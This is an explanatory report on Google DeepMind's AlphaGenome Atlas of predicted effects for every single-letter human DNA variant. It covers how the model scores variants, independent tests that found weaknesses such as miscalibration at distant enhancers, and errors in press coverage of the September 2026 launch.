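# How scientists and the press received Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas in September 2026

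## What AlphaGenome Atlas is

AlphaGenome Atlas is a searchable database of predictions about human DNA. For every possible single-letter change in the human genome, it gives an AI model's estimate of what the change would do inside a cell. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, released it on 8 September 2026, free for non-commercial research. The laboratory had introduced the model, AlphaGenome, in June 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

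The intended users are mostly researchers with the common problem of having a long list of variants, from a patient or from a study of many people, and not knowing which of them matter.

### Letters, genes and variants

DNA is a long double chain of four chemical units called bases: adenine (A), cytosine (C), guanine (G) and thymine (T). A always pairs with T, and C with G, so the sequence of one strand determines the other. The human genome has about 3 billion of these pairs. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, a related molecule, and for many genes that RNA is the template for a protein.

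About 2% of the genome, called coding DNA, contains instructions for making proteins. The rest is called non-coding DNA, and some of it controls when and where genes are active, which is how a liver cell and a neuron can make different proteins from the same genome.

A single-letter variant, or single-nucleotide variant (SNV), is a change of one DNA letter to another at one position. In coding DNA, a biologist can often work out the immediate consequence from a table. Cells translate RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet, or codon, stands for an amino acid or a stop. In DNA letters, GAG stands for glutamic acid. Changing the last letter to make GAA leaves the protein the same, because GAA also stands for glutamic acid. Changing the middle letter to make GTG puts valine in the protein instead. That swap, at one position in a haemoglobin gene, causes sickle-cell disease in people who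 inherit it from both parents. Changing the first letter to make TAG, a stop codon, ends the protein early. The biologist therefore knows which protein to look at and where, though it can still be hard to tell how much harm a given amino-acid swap does. DeepMind built a separate model, AlphaMissense, for that question in 2023.

Non-coding DNA has no equivalent of the codon table, and a variant there can act in several ways, including by disrupting splicing. Most human genes carry the instructions for a protein in pieces, so the cell copies the whole gene into RNA, cuts out the stretches in between and joins the rest. Short sequences mark where to cut, and one changed letter can erase a cutting site or create a false one. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper on the model, describes a G-to-C change in the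 collagen gene *COL6A2*. RNA from a person with one altered copy contained a new joint and a piece that was longer than normal. Variants in coding DNA can also disrupt splicing, including some that look harmless in the codon table.

Other variants change how much of a protein a cell makes, but not the protein itself. A promoter is the DNA at the start of a gene, where copying into RNA begins. Transcription factors, the proteins that turn genes on or off, attach there to short patterns of DNA letters, and a variant that disrupts one of these patterns can reduce the gene's activity. Enhancers are stretches of non-coding DNA that raise a gene's activity, often from far away. In some patients with T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a tiny insertion creates a binding site for the transcription factor MYB. This forms a new enhancer 7,500 letters from *TAL1*, a gene that drives the cancer when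 overactive.

A person's genome differs from the standard reference sequence at several million positions, and nearly all of those differences do no noticeable harm. More than 98% of observed human variation is non-coding, according to Avsec and colleagues. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (2026), a commentary in the journal *Cell Research*, states that most of the variation associated with traits and diseases is also non-coding. So a geneticist looking for the causal variant, the one that produces a patient's disease rather than merely accompanying it, cannot just discard the non-coding variants. For each candidate, the geneticist has to find out at least which gene it affects, how, and in which cells. The effect of a variant that matters only in the brain may not show up in a blood sample.

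### How AlphaGenome scores a variant

AlphaGenome takes in a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long and predicts what laboratory instruments would record along it. It outputs "tracks", which are rows of values that line up with the DNA. One track might give the amount of RNA that liver cells make from each letter. Another might show how open the chromatin is. Chromatin is DNA packaged with protein, and it has to loosen before most transcription factors can get in. Other tracks cover splicing, where particular transcription factors attach, and which parts of the DNA touch when it folds. For human DNA, the model predicts 5,930 tracks of 11 types, each tied to a tissue, a cell type or a laboratory cell line. The most detailed tracks have a value for every letter, while the folding maps work in blocks of 2,048 letters.

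The million letters are there mainly because of enhancers. A model that takes in only 10,000 letters can be very precise about a splice site and still miss a switch that sits 200,000 letters away. Of 471 enhancer–gene pairs that experiments have confirmed, 465 fall within a million letters, Avsec and colleagues report. (Having the enhancer in view does not guarantee that the model gives it the right weight. They also found that AlphaGenome underestimates the effect of very distant ones.)

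To score a variant, the software runs the model twice, once on the original sequence and once on the same sequence with the variant written in. Everything else stays fixed, so any difference between the two sets of tracks comes from the variant. The software then picks out the part of each track that bears on the question and boils the difference down to a number. For chromatin, that part is a small window around the variant. For gene activity it is the gene itself, which may be a long way off, and for splicing it is the splice site or joint where the two predictions differ most. If *f*(*x*) is the predicted track for a sequence *x*, the score summarises

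*f*(changed sequence) − *f*(original sequence)

over the chosen part. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, which documents a successor model, AlphaGenome 2, describes essentially the same procedure.

One of the worked examples in the *Nature* paper concerns an A on chromosome 22 that changes to C. People with the C make less RNA from a nearby gene, *APOL4*; that much is known from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in tissues from many donors. AlphaGenome gives the variant a score of −1.52 for *APOL4* in colon tissue, and the minus sign means a drop, in agreement with the measurements. (The measured effect is −0.709, but on a different scale, so only the signs are comparable.)

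The developers then changed the surrounding letters one by one on a computer to see which of them the prediction depended on, a technique geneticists call in silico mutagenesis. A window of 20 letters takes 60 predictions, since each letter has three alternatives. The result pointed to a splice site that the variant breaks, which would leave the cell with faulty RNA and less of it.

### From one variant to 9 billion

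DeepMind made the Atlas by in silico mutagenesis of the entire human genome, running AlphaGenome on every possible single-letter variant and storing the results. There are about 9 billion of these variants, because each of the genome's about 3 billion positions has three alternative letters.

Outside researchers could already use the model, but only on a much smaller scale. Google DeepMind says in its instructions that the model's online service is well suited to jobs that need thousands of predictions but probably unsuitable for more than a million. The model also takes a little under a second per variant on an Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip. At one variant per second, a single chip would need about 285 years to process 9 billion variants. The Atlas stores predictions that have already been computed, so a query is "a database lookup", in the words of Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, a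 guide to software that connects to the Atlas.

The team also scored more than 100 million insertions and deletions of DNA letters. It could not cover every possible one, because an insertion can have any length and sequence. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion*, a report for *Fortune*, explains that the team used those already observed in population databases such as UK Biobank. "Every possible change" in the Atlas therefore means every possible single-letter change, made one at a time to the reference genome. Real people carry millions of variants together, and there are about 40 billion billion possible pairs alone.

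The Atlas contains about 27,000 predictions per variant on average. This is more than the number of tracks, partly because one track can yield several scores, such as one for each gene near the variant. Switzerland Omics (2026), a Swiss genomics site that published a close reading of the Atlas manuscript, notes that the figure falls to roughly 15,000 without a class of supplementary scores. At 27,000 predictions each, 9 billion variants produce some 243 trillion numbers. This is consistent with the Atlas's stated size of 1 petabyte (a million gigabytes), which works out at about four bytes per number, the usual space for a decimal in scientific computing.

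Few users will want the whole petabyte of data. The summary table, which gives one overall score for each single-letter variant, is 88.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

### What the database contains

The launch post, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), lists four parts. The first and by far the largest is the collection of molecular predictions just described, which spans hundreds of human and mouse cell types and tissues. The second is the AlphaGenome Variant Impact score, or AVI score, a single number that ranks a variant's predicted impact against that of all other single-letter variants, both coding and non-coding. It draws on AlphaGenome, AlphaMissense and some other information. The third is a breakdown of each AVI score, which shows how much of it comes from splicing, gene activity, protein change and other factors. The fourth is a catalogue of more than 2,500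 DNA motifs, short sequences that recur throughout the genome, with their locations. Many of them are sites where transcription factors bind, like the one for MYB in the leukaemia example.

Switzerland Omics points out that people easily confuse the names. AlphaGenome is the model, the Atlas is its stored output plus the extras, and AVI is a second, much smaller model that condenses part of that output into a rank. A good result for one does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a variant in coding DNA may get a high AVI score because AlphaMissense rates it as harmful, with no contribution from AlphaGenome.

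### Predictions, not measurements

Each entry in the Atlas records what AlphaGenome calculates an experiment would show. For nearly all of the 9 billion variants, nobody has done that experiment, and many of the variants may never have been seen in a living person. Most of the familiar large genetics databases record observations instead. GTEx holds measurements of RNA from donated tissue, and gnomAD records which variants were found in the DNA of a large number of people, and how often.

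DeepMind has built a similar resource before, the AlphaFold Database of predicted protein structures. In 2022 it grew to more than 200 million structures, when researchers had determined about 190,000 by experiment, so it held roughly a thousand predictions for every measured structure. The ratio for the Atlas is harder to calculate, because an "effect" can mean any of thousands of measurements in hundreds of cell types. As a rough comparison, the Atlas covers about 11 million times as many variants as the 796 that the team made and tested in the laboratory in one experiment on a single gene, *DNM1*.

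DeepMind trained AlphaGenome in two stages. It first fitted several "teacher" models to experimental data aligned with the reference genome. It then trained a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' output, including their output on sequences with random mutations. This made the student faster and better at predicting the effects of variants, but its training targets for mutated sequences were other models' predictions rather than laboratory results. AlphaGenome therefore infers the effects of variants from how the normal genome behaves. It was trained on many working splice sites and promoters, and it estimates what happens when one of them loses a letter.

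The Atlas's predictions can be very good, but they can be poor for distant enhancers even when they are good for splice sites, and the Atlas covers both. Žiga Avsec, who leads DeepMind's genomics work, told Kahn that the predictions were "accurate enough to really point us in the right direction with downstream studies", but that researchers should not take them for "the universal truth".

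## How AlphaGenome was received and tested before the Atlas

DeepMind posted a preprint on AlphaGenome and opened the model to researchers on 25 June 2025, more than 14 months before the Atlas came out. *Nature* published the finished paper on 28 January 2026. By August 2026, many geneticists outside the company had commented on the model, and a few had checked its predictions against laboratory measurements. Most of what they found also applies to the Atlas, because it stores the same model's predictions.

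### "Dark matter" and junk DNA

Early coverage borrowed a term from astronomy, "dark matter", for non-coding DNA. *Nature*'s news story about the preprint described AlphaGenome as tackling the "dark matter" in our DNA, though its subheading said the tool was "still in its infancy". Seven months later, Scientific American used the phrase again in *Google DeepMind unleashes new AI to investigate DNA’s ‘dark matter’*. The phrase makes it sound as if all non-coding DNA has a hidden function.

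Laurence Moran, a retired biochemist at the University of Toronto, thinks that about 90% of the genome is junk, meaning DNA with no function. *Will AlphaGenome from Google DeepMind help us understand the human genome?* (2026), a post on Moran's blog Sandwalk, mainly criticizes the model's training data. The short patterns that transcription factors bind to occur by chance in any long sequence, so proteins attach to DNA in many places where they do nothing useful. Public databases such as ENCODE, one of AlphaGenome's main sources, record these places along with the sites that do regulate genes. Moran found nothing in the preprint about telling the two apart, and expected the model to "perpetuate the misinformation in the current databases".

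Moran gets the method partly wrong. The post describes a program that compares a person's DNA with an annotated reference genome, whereas AlphaGenome predicts measurements from the sequence itself. But the objection still holds, because a model that has learned to predict where proteins bind will also predict binding that has no function. A variant that abolishes such a binding site can get a high score that is correct but has no medical significance.

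Moran would rather see DeepMind use the half a million or more sequenced human genomes to find the positions where natural selection removes changes. A commenter replied that selection is hard to trace in regulatory DNA, and cited a 2025 comparison of heart tissue from mouse and chicken embryos. Only about 10% of the mouse enhancers had a recognisable counterpart in the chicken's sequence, yet several of those without one still worked as enhancers in living animals. This is a harsh test, because mouse and chicken last shared an ancestor some 320 million years ago. Moran answered that a stretch of DNA can switch on a gene in an experiment and still be of no use to the animal. Better predictions of molecular effects will not settle this dispute, which is much older than AlphaGenome.

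### The verdicts of January 2026

Many more scientists commented on the *Nature* paper, most of them favourably. Quite a few of the people best placed to judge the model have some connection with DeepMind or its parent company.

Ben Lehner, head of generative and synthetic genomics at the Wellcome Sanger Institute near Cambridge, had the most evidence to draw on. The institute had tested AlphaGenome with more than half a million new experiments and found that it did "indeed perform very well", according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*, a set of comments gathered for journalists. Lehner also called the model "far from perfect" and said the main obstacle is that most biological datasets are too small and too poorly standardised for training AI. Lehner has some research funding from DeepMind and a small collaboration with it, but had no part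 in developing AlphaGenome. Lehner's comment includes no test results, so readers cannot check from it how well the model performed.

David Kelley runs a research group at Calico Life Sciences, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and worked with the AlphaGenome team on an earlier model. Kelley told Scientific American that, on the best evaluations available, the developers had pushed the field forward "a little bit", and described this as "incremental but real progress". But Kelley called the model's long input a major engineering breakthrough.

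Anshul Kundaje, a computational biologist at Stanford University who had no part in the project, sounded more enthusiastic. He told *Science News* that the model was "quite a leap forward in its overall utility", a remark that *Smithsonian* magazine repeated. Kelley and Kundaje may not disagree much. Kelley was talking about test scores and Kundaje about usefulness, and a tool that does everything about as well as specialized tools can be much more useful even if its scores are only slightly better. Kundaje's group has since helped develop a version of the model for PyTorch, a popular programming framework, according to the community blog Genomics × AI (2026).

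Xianghua Li, a lecturer in medical and molecular genetics at King's College London, also saw the main achievement as putting so many predictions in one system. Taken one at a time, Li said, they were as good as those of the best existing tools, "but not better". Li added that the model had uncovered no new biology and that its predictions were not ready for the clinic. (Li did not answer the Science Media Centre's request to declare any interests.)

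Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute in London, called AlphaGenome "a major milestone" and expected it to immediately replace the standard tools for splicing. Goldstone declared no interests and has not worked on AlphaGenome, though DeepMind has a laboratory at the Crick.

Splicing also drew the harshest criticism of the model. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, told The New York Times (2026) of such programs, "I see no value in them at all right now." His reasoning resembles Moran's. In his view, biologists still have no agreed list of human splice sites after 25 years of work, so a model that learns from one of the existing lists learns its errors too.

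Goldstone has the better case on this point. Errors in a catalogue would matter most if the catalogue were also the only test of the model. Avsec and colleagues also tested AlphaGenome on variants that change splicing in RNA from GTEx donors, and on variants whose effect on splicing other researchers had measured in cells, and it ranked at or near the top.

### Twenty-five out of 26

The abstract of the *Nature* paper reports that AlphaGenome matched or beat the strongest rival in 25 of 26 evaluations of variant effects, the figure that journalists repeated most. The preprint had put it at 24. A second tally, 22 of 24, covers predicted tracks for stretches of the genome that the model had not seen in training.

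AlphaGenome's total of 25 is impressive because the tests compare it with different models, including specialists such as SpliceAI for splicing and ChromBPNet for chromatin, and Borzoi, an earlier generalist, for gene activity. Generalist models have often lost to specialists, but AlphaGenome mostly did not.

The count is a poor guide to accuracy, though, because a tie, a narrow win and a large win each add one to it, and because the best model available may still be poor at the task.

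In the paper, Avsec and colleagues compared AlphaGenome's predictions with measured effects in 17,675 cases from GTEx in which a particular variant very probably alters a particular gene's activity in a particular tissue. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean that predictions and measurements put the cases in the same order and 0 that the two orders are unrelated. When they ignored the plus and minus signs and compared only the size of each effect, the correlation fell to 0.10. The model was therefore fairly good at telling whether a variant turns a gene up or down, but close to useless at telling which of two variants has the bigger effect.

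Part of that drop comes from the data. GTEx reports an effect relative to how much the gene's activity varies from person to person, so halving a gene's activity can look like a large effect in one gene and a small one in another. All 17,675 cases also involve variants with a detectable effect, so the test doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes them from variants without one. The drop was smaller for variants that change how open the chromatin is, where an ordinary correlation went from 0.74 with signs to 0.45 without. For the binding of one transcription factor, SPI1, it went from 0.55 to 0.12.

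Small choices in scoring can also change the results. CAGI5 is a public challenge to predict the measured effects of thousands of regulatory variants. Alan Murphy, Alejandra Durán and Peter Koo ran AlphaGenome on part of it in February 2026 and described the result in Genomics × AI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*. Koo, a computational biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, was not involved in developing the model and had called it "an engineering marvel" in The New York Times. DeepMind's protocol adds up the predicted change in chromatin over the central 501 letters. Murphy, Durán and Koo narrowed that to 384, to match the length of DNA in the experiments, and AlphaGenome's result improved by 25%. The improvement gives no sign that DeepMind had inflated its model's performance, but it does mean that a narrow lead over a rival may reflect how each model was tuned.

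DeepMind's team also chose the 26 evaluations, which overlap. For instance, the team used GTEx variants to test whether the model correctly predicts an effect's direction, its size, and which of several variants causes it. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, who declared no financial conflicts, told the Science Media Centre that the results were promising rather than final. Faisal wanted more groups to reproduce them, and he wanted evaluation panels to be fixed in advance.

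Koo's group has a more basic worry about all models of this type. *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, a review in *Nature Genetics* by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), reports that these models do well on stretches of the genome held back from training, but less consistently on genetic variants and new cellular contexts. This makes sense, because two stretches of the genome differ in thousands of ways, and a model can use any of those differences to tell an active stretch from a quiet one. A variant differs from the reference sequence by a single letter, so the model has to predict that letter's effect.

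### Two edits near the *RHD* gene

The most direct way to check a prediction is to make the change in a living cell. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants* (2026), Liu, Shen and colleagues at Harvard-affiliated hospitals in Boston and the Broad Institute did this for *RHD*, the gene for the protein that makes blood Rh-positive. People make different amounts of this protein, which matters for matching blood donors with recipients, and variants in coding DNA do not explain all the differences.

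The team used AlphaGenome to score changes throughout the *RHD* gene and in the 10,000 letters on either side, looking for ones that would reduce its activity. From the candidates they chose two very rare single-letter variants that nobody had studied in detail. They are 12 letters apart, within about 50 letters of the gene's start. AlphaGenome predicted a steep drop in *RHD* activity for one, a G-to-A change, and a modest drop for the other, a C-to-T change.

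The team then made the edits in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line that produces the RHD protein. They used a base editor, which swaps a DNA letter without cutting through both strands. Three days after adding the editor, they measured the gene's RNA, and they used a fluorescent antibody to measure the protein on the cells' surface. Both fell, and they fell further with the G-to-A edit, as AlphaGenome had predicted.

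As far as Liu and colleagues know, nobody had followed an AlphaGenome prediction all the way to a change in a protein before. But the test covered only two variants, so random guessing would get their order right half the time. The team picked both sites from a search for variants that lower the gene's activity and included none that AlphaGenome predicted would have no effect, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. The editor also changed some neighbouring letters at the G-to-A site. AlphaGenome predicts a drop for each of those changes too, so the measured fall is consistent with its predictions but can't all be attributed to the one variant. The paper is also inconsistent about the weaker edit. Its results section reports a marked reduction in gene activity for both edits, while its discussion reports that lower-impact sites failed to produce meaningful changes.

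*Functional motif detection via in silico ablation using AlphaGenome* covers more of the genome but tests the model less directly. The researchers erased binding sites for the transcription factor C/EBPβ from the sequence on a computer and recorded how AlphaGenome's prediction changed for a chemical mark found on active enhancers. They compared these changes with those in multiple myeloma cells in which the gene for C/EBPβ had been knocked out. The mark declined in both at key sites, but the two disagreed at some others. The researchers' biological explanations for the disagreements may well be right, since removing a protein from a cell disturbs much more than one binding site, but they came up with them after seeing the results.

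### Fifteen promoters and enhancers

In July 2026, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, a preprint by a single author unaffiliated with DeepMind, examined whether a given AlphaGenome score means the same thing everywhere in the genome. Users with long lists of variants often want a single cutoff above which a variant deserves attention. DeepMind has not recommended one, and a single cutoff only makes sense if the scores are on a common scale.

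The author compared the model with measurements that Kircher and colleagues had published in 2019. Kircher's team had taken short stretches of DNA that control disease-related genes, made versions with each letter changed in turn, and attached them to a reporter gene, whose product is easy to measure. They then put these constructs into cells and measured how much each change raised or lowered the reporter's output. The preprint uses 15 of these control regions, with a total of 20,549 single-letter variants.

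For each region, the author divided the spread of AlphaGenome's predictions around their median by the spread of the measured effects around theirs. The ratio would be about 1 everywhere if the model's scale were right, but it ranged from 0.03 to 5.79. At the eight promoters, all within 500 letters of the gene's start, the median ratio was 2.26, so the predictions were too widely spread. At the five enhancers more than 10,000 letters away, it was 0.10, so the predictions were far too bunched up.

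These are seven of the 15 regions, in order of distance. The last column shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects within each region.

| Gene controlled | Letters from gene's start | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
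| *IRF6* | 9,947 | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *BCL11A* | 58,414 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 122,967 | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* | 335,101 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

An AlphaGenome score of 0.1, which means a predicted rise of about 10% in the gene's RNA, is unremarkable for a variant in the *HBB* promoter, where the predictions have a spread of 0.687. In the *SORT1* enhancer, the same score is more than 12 times the spread and would be exceptional. A cutoff of 0.1 would therefore flag much of the *HBB* promoter and almost nothing in the *SORT1* enhancer, even though changes to the *SORT1* enhancer had effects about twice as widely spread in the laboratory as changes to the *HBB* promoter. No single correction factor can fix this, because scores need to be scaled down in some regions and up in others.

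The author then pooled all 20,549 variants and ranked them by the size of their scores. A variant with a measurable effect outranked one without about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The author attributes the low figure to differences in scale between regions. But dividing each score by its region's spread, which removes those differences, raised the figure only to 59%, and with 15 regions even that gain could be chance. If scale were the main problem, this correction should have helped much more.

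The last column of the table suggests a simpler cause, which is that AlphaGenome did not rank the variants very well in many of the 15 regions. The median rank correlation across them is 0.19. The preprint's conclusion that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within a region fits the *TERT* promoter better than most of the others.

The preprint's most striking example is C228T, a variant in the *TERT* promoter. It is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer, and it had the largest effect of 777 variants measured in glioblastoma cells. AlphaGenome correctly predicted the direction of the effect but ranked the variant 14th. The author presents this as a demotion, but a laboratory testing AlphaGenome's top 20 candidates would still have found it.

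Reporter experiments are also an imperfect benchmark, as the author partly concedes. They place an enhancer close to the reporter gene, however far it normally is from the gene it regulates. The *SORT1* enhancer is normally 123,000 letters from its gene, and AlphaGenome was predicting its effect at that distance, so some of the shrinkage could be correct. Finding out how much would require experiments that disturb distant enhancers in their normal positions in the genome.

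### Distant enhancers

Scientists had suspected from the start that AlphaGenome was weaker at predicting the effects of DNA far from a gene. Marc Mansour, a haematologist at University College London, had spent years working out how mutations near *TAL1* cause leukaemia. When DeepMind's team shared the model's predictions for those mutations, Mansour found them "quite mind-blowing", but also told The New York Times that the model becomes less powerful with distance from the gene. In April 2026, *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, by Murphy, Koo and a colleague, listed rigorous testing against experiments on distant control regions as an open problem.

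In these experiments, researchers switch off a control region in living cells and record what happens to a gene's activity. Avsec and colleagues used a collection of them to test whether AlphaGenome could identify which enhancers act on which genes, which is a different skill from predicting how much an enhancer matters. In earlier models of the same type, distant control regions had little influence on the predictions, and the models made much less use of distant DNA than their input length suggested.

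A model can rank enhancers correctly and still underestimate their effects. Suppose switching off three enhancers cuts a gene's activity by 60%, 30% and 10%, but the model predicts 12%, 6% and 2%. The order is right, but each prediction is five times too small. Users could correct a uniform shortfall by multiplying by five, but if the shortfall grew with distance, a strong, distant enhancer could score lower than a weak, nearby one. AlphaGenome's developers say it underestimates the effects of very distant enhancers, so the shrinkage in the July preprint is probably in part a real error.

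One likely reason is that as a model covers DNA further from a gene, it includes more stretches that resemble enhancers but do not affect that gene. A model that cannot distinguish these from the gene's real enhancers will make fewer large errors in training if it gives little weight to both.

Even a thorough test on switched-off enhancers would not settle how good the Atlas is, because switching off a whole control region disturbs it much more than changing one of its letters. For now, a low score is weaker evidence of harmlessness for a variant in a distant enhancer than for one in a promoter. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that AlphaGenome 2, which DeepMind released in November 2026, is better at linking enhancers to their genes. The September Atlas, however, contains the first model's predictions.

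## How the press reported the launch

Journalists who covered the launch of the Atlas on 8 September 2026 made little use of those independent tests. Most of their material came from DeepMind, which held a press briefing, published a long blog post and supplied at least one comment from an early user. The reports get most of the basic facts right, but some contain errors that would mislead readers about what the Atlas covers or is for. The reports also quote very few scientists unconnected to the project.

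### The briefing

Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of science, told reporters that any researcher in the world could for the first time access a comprehensive map of human genetic variation "by simply opening a browser". Kahn quoted the line in *Fortune*, as did Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*.

Kohli's line is fair if "map" means AlphaGenome's predictions. Before the launch, a biologist who wanted them had to write code, either to run the model or to send variants to its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use it. But the line goes too far if it refers to human genetics in general. Researchers have been able to look up the human genome in a web browser since about 2000, and gnomAD's website shows which variants people carry. The developers of CADD, a widely used measure of how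 harmful a variant is likely to be, scored every possible single-letter variant in 2014, so the Atlas is not the first resource to do this. Switzerland Omics points out that looking up stored predictions to rank variants "is not a new category of analysis". The Atlas adds thousands of specific predictions about what each variant does in particular cells.

Kohli also presented the Atlas as a continuation of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to determine the whole human DNA sequence. He likened that project to buying a book and said that "we did not understand how to read it". About 8% of the sequence was still missing in 2003, although Kahn writes that the project mapped the entire sequence that year. Researchers first published a complete human sequence in 2022. The Atlas uses GRCh38, an updated version of the project's reference sequence, so it has no entries for the stretches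 that GRCh38 still lacks.

The two projects also produced different kinds of results. Sequencing machines read the letters from real DNA, so another laboratory could check them by sequencing the same DNA again. The Atlas contains a model's predictions, and people have checked only a few of them.

In its shorter announcement, on Google's company blog, Google DeepMind also identifies Kohli as chief scientist of Google Cloud, the business through which DeepMind plans to offer the Atlas to companies. Neither *Fortune* nor *Scientific American* mentions this second title.

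### Whom the reporters quoted

*Fortune* published its report at 10 a.m. New York time. *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (Constantin, 2026), on the technology site The Next Web, focused on the early results and licensing. SiliconANGLE published *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) that evening.

| Report | Headline claim | People quoted or featured | Limits mentioned |
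|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn, *Fortune* | DeepMind has published AI predictions for all 9 billion changes | Quotes Kohli and Žiga Avsec (DeepMind staff), Gareth Hawkes and Julia Zeitlinger (collaborators), and Ewan Birney (partner institute) | Can miss effects in enhancers; less accurate than AlphaFold; limited on indirect effects; no substitute for experiments |
| Scientific American | The Atlas "could transform our understanding of genetic diseases" | Quotes Kohli and Avsec (DeepMind staff) and Jonathan Sebat (outside expert) | "Far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database; single-letter changes alone can't give the full picture of every genetic disease |
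| Constantin, The Next Web | The map "could speed up rare disease research" | Describes work by Hawkes and Laura Covill (collaborators) | No published price for commercial users |
| SiliconANGLE | The Atlas "maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes" | Quotes Avsec (DeepMind staff), Hawkes and Zeitlinger (collaborators) | Much the same as *Fortune* |

*Fortune*, *Scientific American* and SiliconANGLE quote six people between them, two of whom work for DeepMind. Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, and Zeitlinger, of the Stowers Institute for Medical Research in Kansas City, used the Atlas before its release and are among the 44 contributors Google DeepMind credits in its launch post. Birney is not on that list, but he directs the European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs the AlphaFold Database with DeepMind and was working to add the AVI score to its own software for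 annotating variants.

The remaining scientist, Sebat, is a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, and is not named in DeepMind's credits. He told Scientific American that his laboratory could save work by looking predictions up instead of computing them. He was commenting on convenience, not on whether the predictions are right.

Reporters had fairly few independent experts to ask for an opinion. The launch post lists Anshul Kundaje and Marc Mansour, who had both praised the original model, among the many people thanked for technical support or feedback. This is not improper, since specialists who help improve a tool are often the people best able to judge it, but readers should know about the connection.

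*Fortune* was more careful than SiliconANGLE about sourcing its quotations. It says that Hawkes's remark about using the Atlas to "shrink the haystack" came from a statement supplied by DeepMind. Birney's comment also came from a statement, though Kahn does not say who provided it. SiliconANGLE prints Hawkes's words without mentioning the statement, so they read as if he had spoken to the site.

DeepMind's launch post also uses the haystack comparison, referring to "needle-in-a-haystack genetic variants", and Avsec told Scientific American that the AVI score helps to "find that needle in the haystack". Hawkes used the comparison again in *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, a University of Exeter press release that repeats a sentence about his results almost word for word from DeepMind's post. The comparison is apt, but its repeated use is not evidence of agreement among independent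 scientists.

*Nature*'s news service also covered the launch on 8 September, under the headline "DeepMind's new genome 'atlas' charts effects of all 9 billion human gene mutations". According to a technology trade site's summary from the same day, DeepMind told *Nature* that about 9,000 researchers had used AlphaGenome's API since its release. The site also reported that an outside researcher told *Nature* the predictions will not replace laboratory experiments or the details of individual cases when doctors diagnose disease.

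SiliconANGLE gives no source for the 9,000 figure and says "only" that many people had used the API because it required coding. In January, SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) had put the number at more than 3,000, so it had roughly tripled in a little over seven months. The need for coding probably deterred some biologists, but Google's terms also kept companies out, and a count of API users excludes anyone who downloaded the model after January and ran it on their own machines.

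### Mistakes in the retelling

SiliconANGLE's report closely resembles *Fortune*'s, and both include the remark that working through all 9 billion variants would have taken human lifetimes. Some of the overlap may come from shared press material, but SiliconANGLE changes the meaning in several places.

The worst misreporting concerned medical use. According to Kahn, DeepMind's paper describes the Atlas as a research tool that can form only part of the evidence behind a clinical diagnosis. SiliconANGLE wrote that the tool "should only be used to form part of a clinical diagnosis", which makes a limit on how far doctors may rely on the predictions sound like an instruction to use them only for diagnosis. The launch post states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use".

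DeepMind released its paper on the Atlas as a preprint, but SiliconANGLE writes that *Nature* published it. The paper *Nature* had published was the one on the AlphaGenome model. SiliconANGLE also dates the model's launch to January 2026, although its own story that month said AlphaGenome had first appeared in June 2025.

SiliconANGLE overstates the result by saying that AlphaGenome "outperformed" its rivals in 25 out of 26 evaluations, whereas Nature Asia's summary of the paper says that it matched or improved on them. SiliconANGLE also understates the result by calling those rivals "nonspecialized" models, when several of them were specialists.

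A smaller discrepancy, which does not change the meaning, is in a quotation. Kahn writes that researchers should not treat the predictions as "the universal truth", quoting only those three words. SiliconANGLE attributes a longer phrase to Avsec, "not be treated as the universal truth". Avsec may have said exactly that on the call, or the site may have turned Kahn's paraphrase into direct speech.

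Constantin's report treats two separate projects as one. It describes Hawkes's analysis of DNA from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then the Broad Institute's work on a variant in the gene *DNM1*. It concludes that a British researcher "produced a result an American institute then checked in the lab". The Broad team was working on an unsolved case of epilepsy, and the laboratory tests concerned *DNM1*, not Hawkes's findings.

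### Does the Atlas leave out coding DNA?

Scientific American reported that AlphaMissense makes predictions for coding DNA and that the new Atlas "covers everything else". This is wrong about the Atlas and misleading about AlphaMissense.

The Atlas includes coding DNA, since its total of 9 billion variants counts changes at every position in the genome. Leaving out the 2% of the genome that codes for proteins would remove about 180 million variants. The launch post also says that the AVI score works for both coding and non-coding regions, and Constantin reports this correctly. Scientific American itself says a few paragraphs later that the score combines predictions from AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, which would make little sense if the Atlas had no coding variants.

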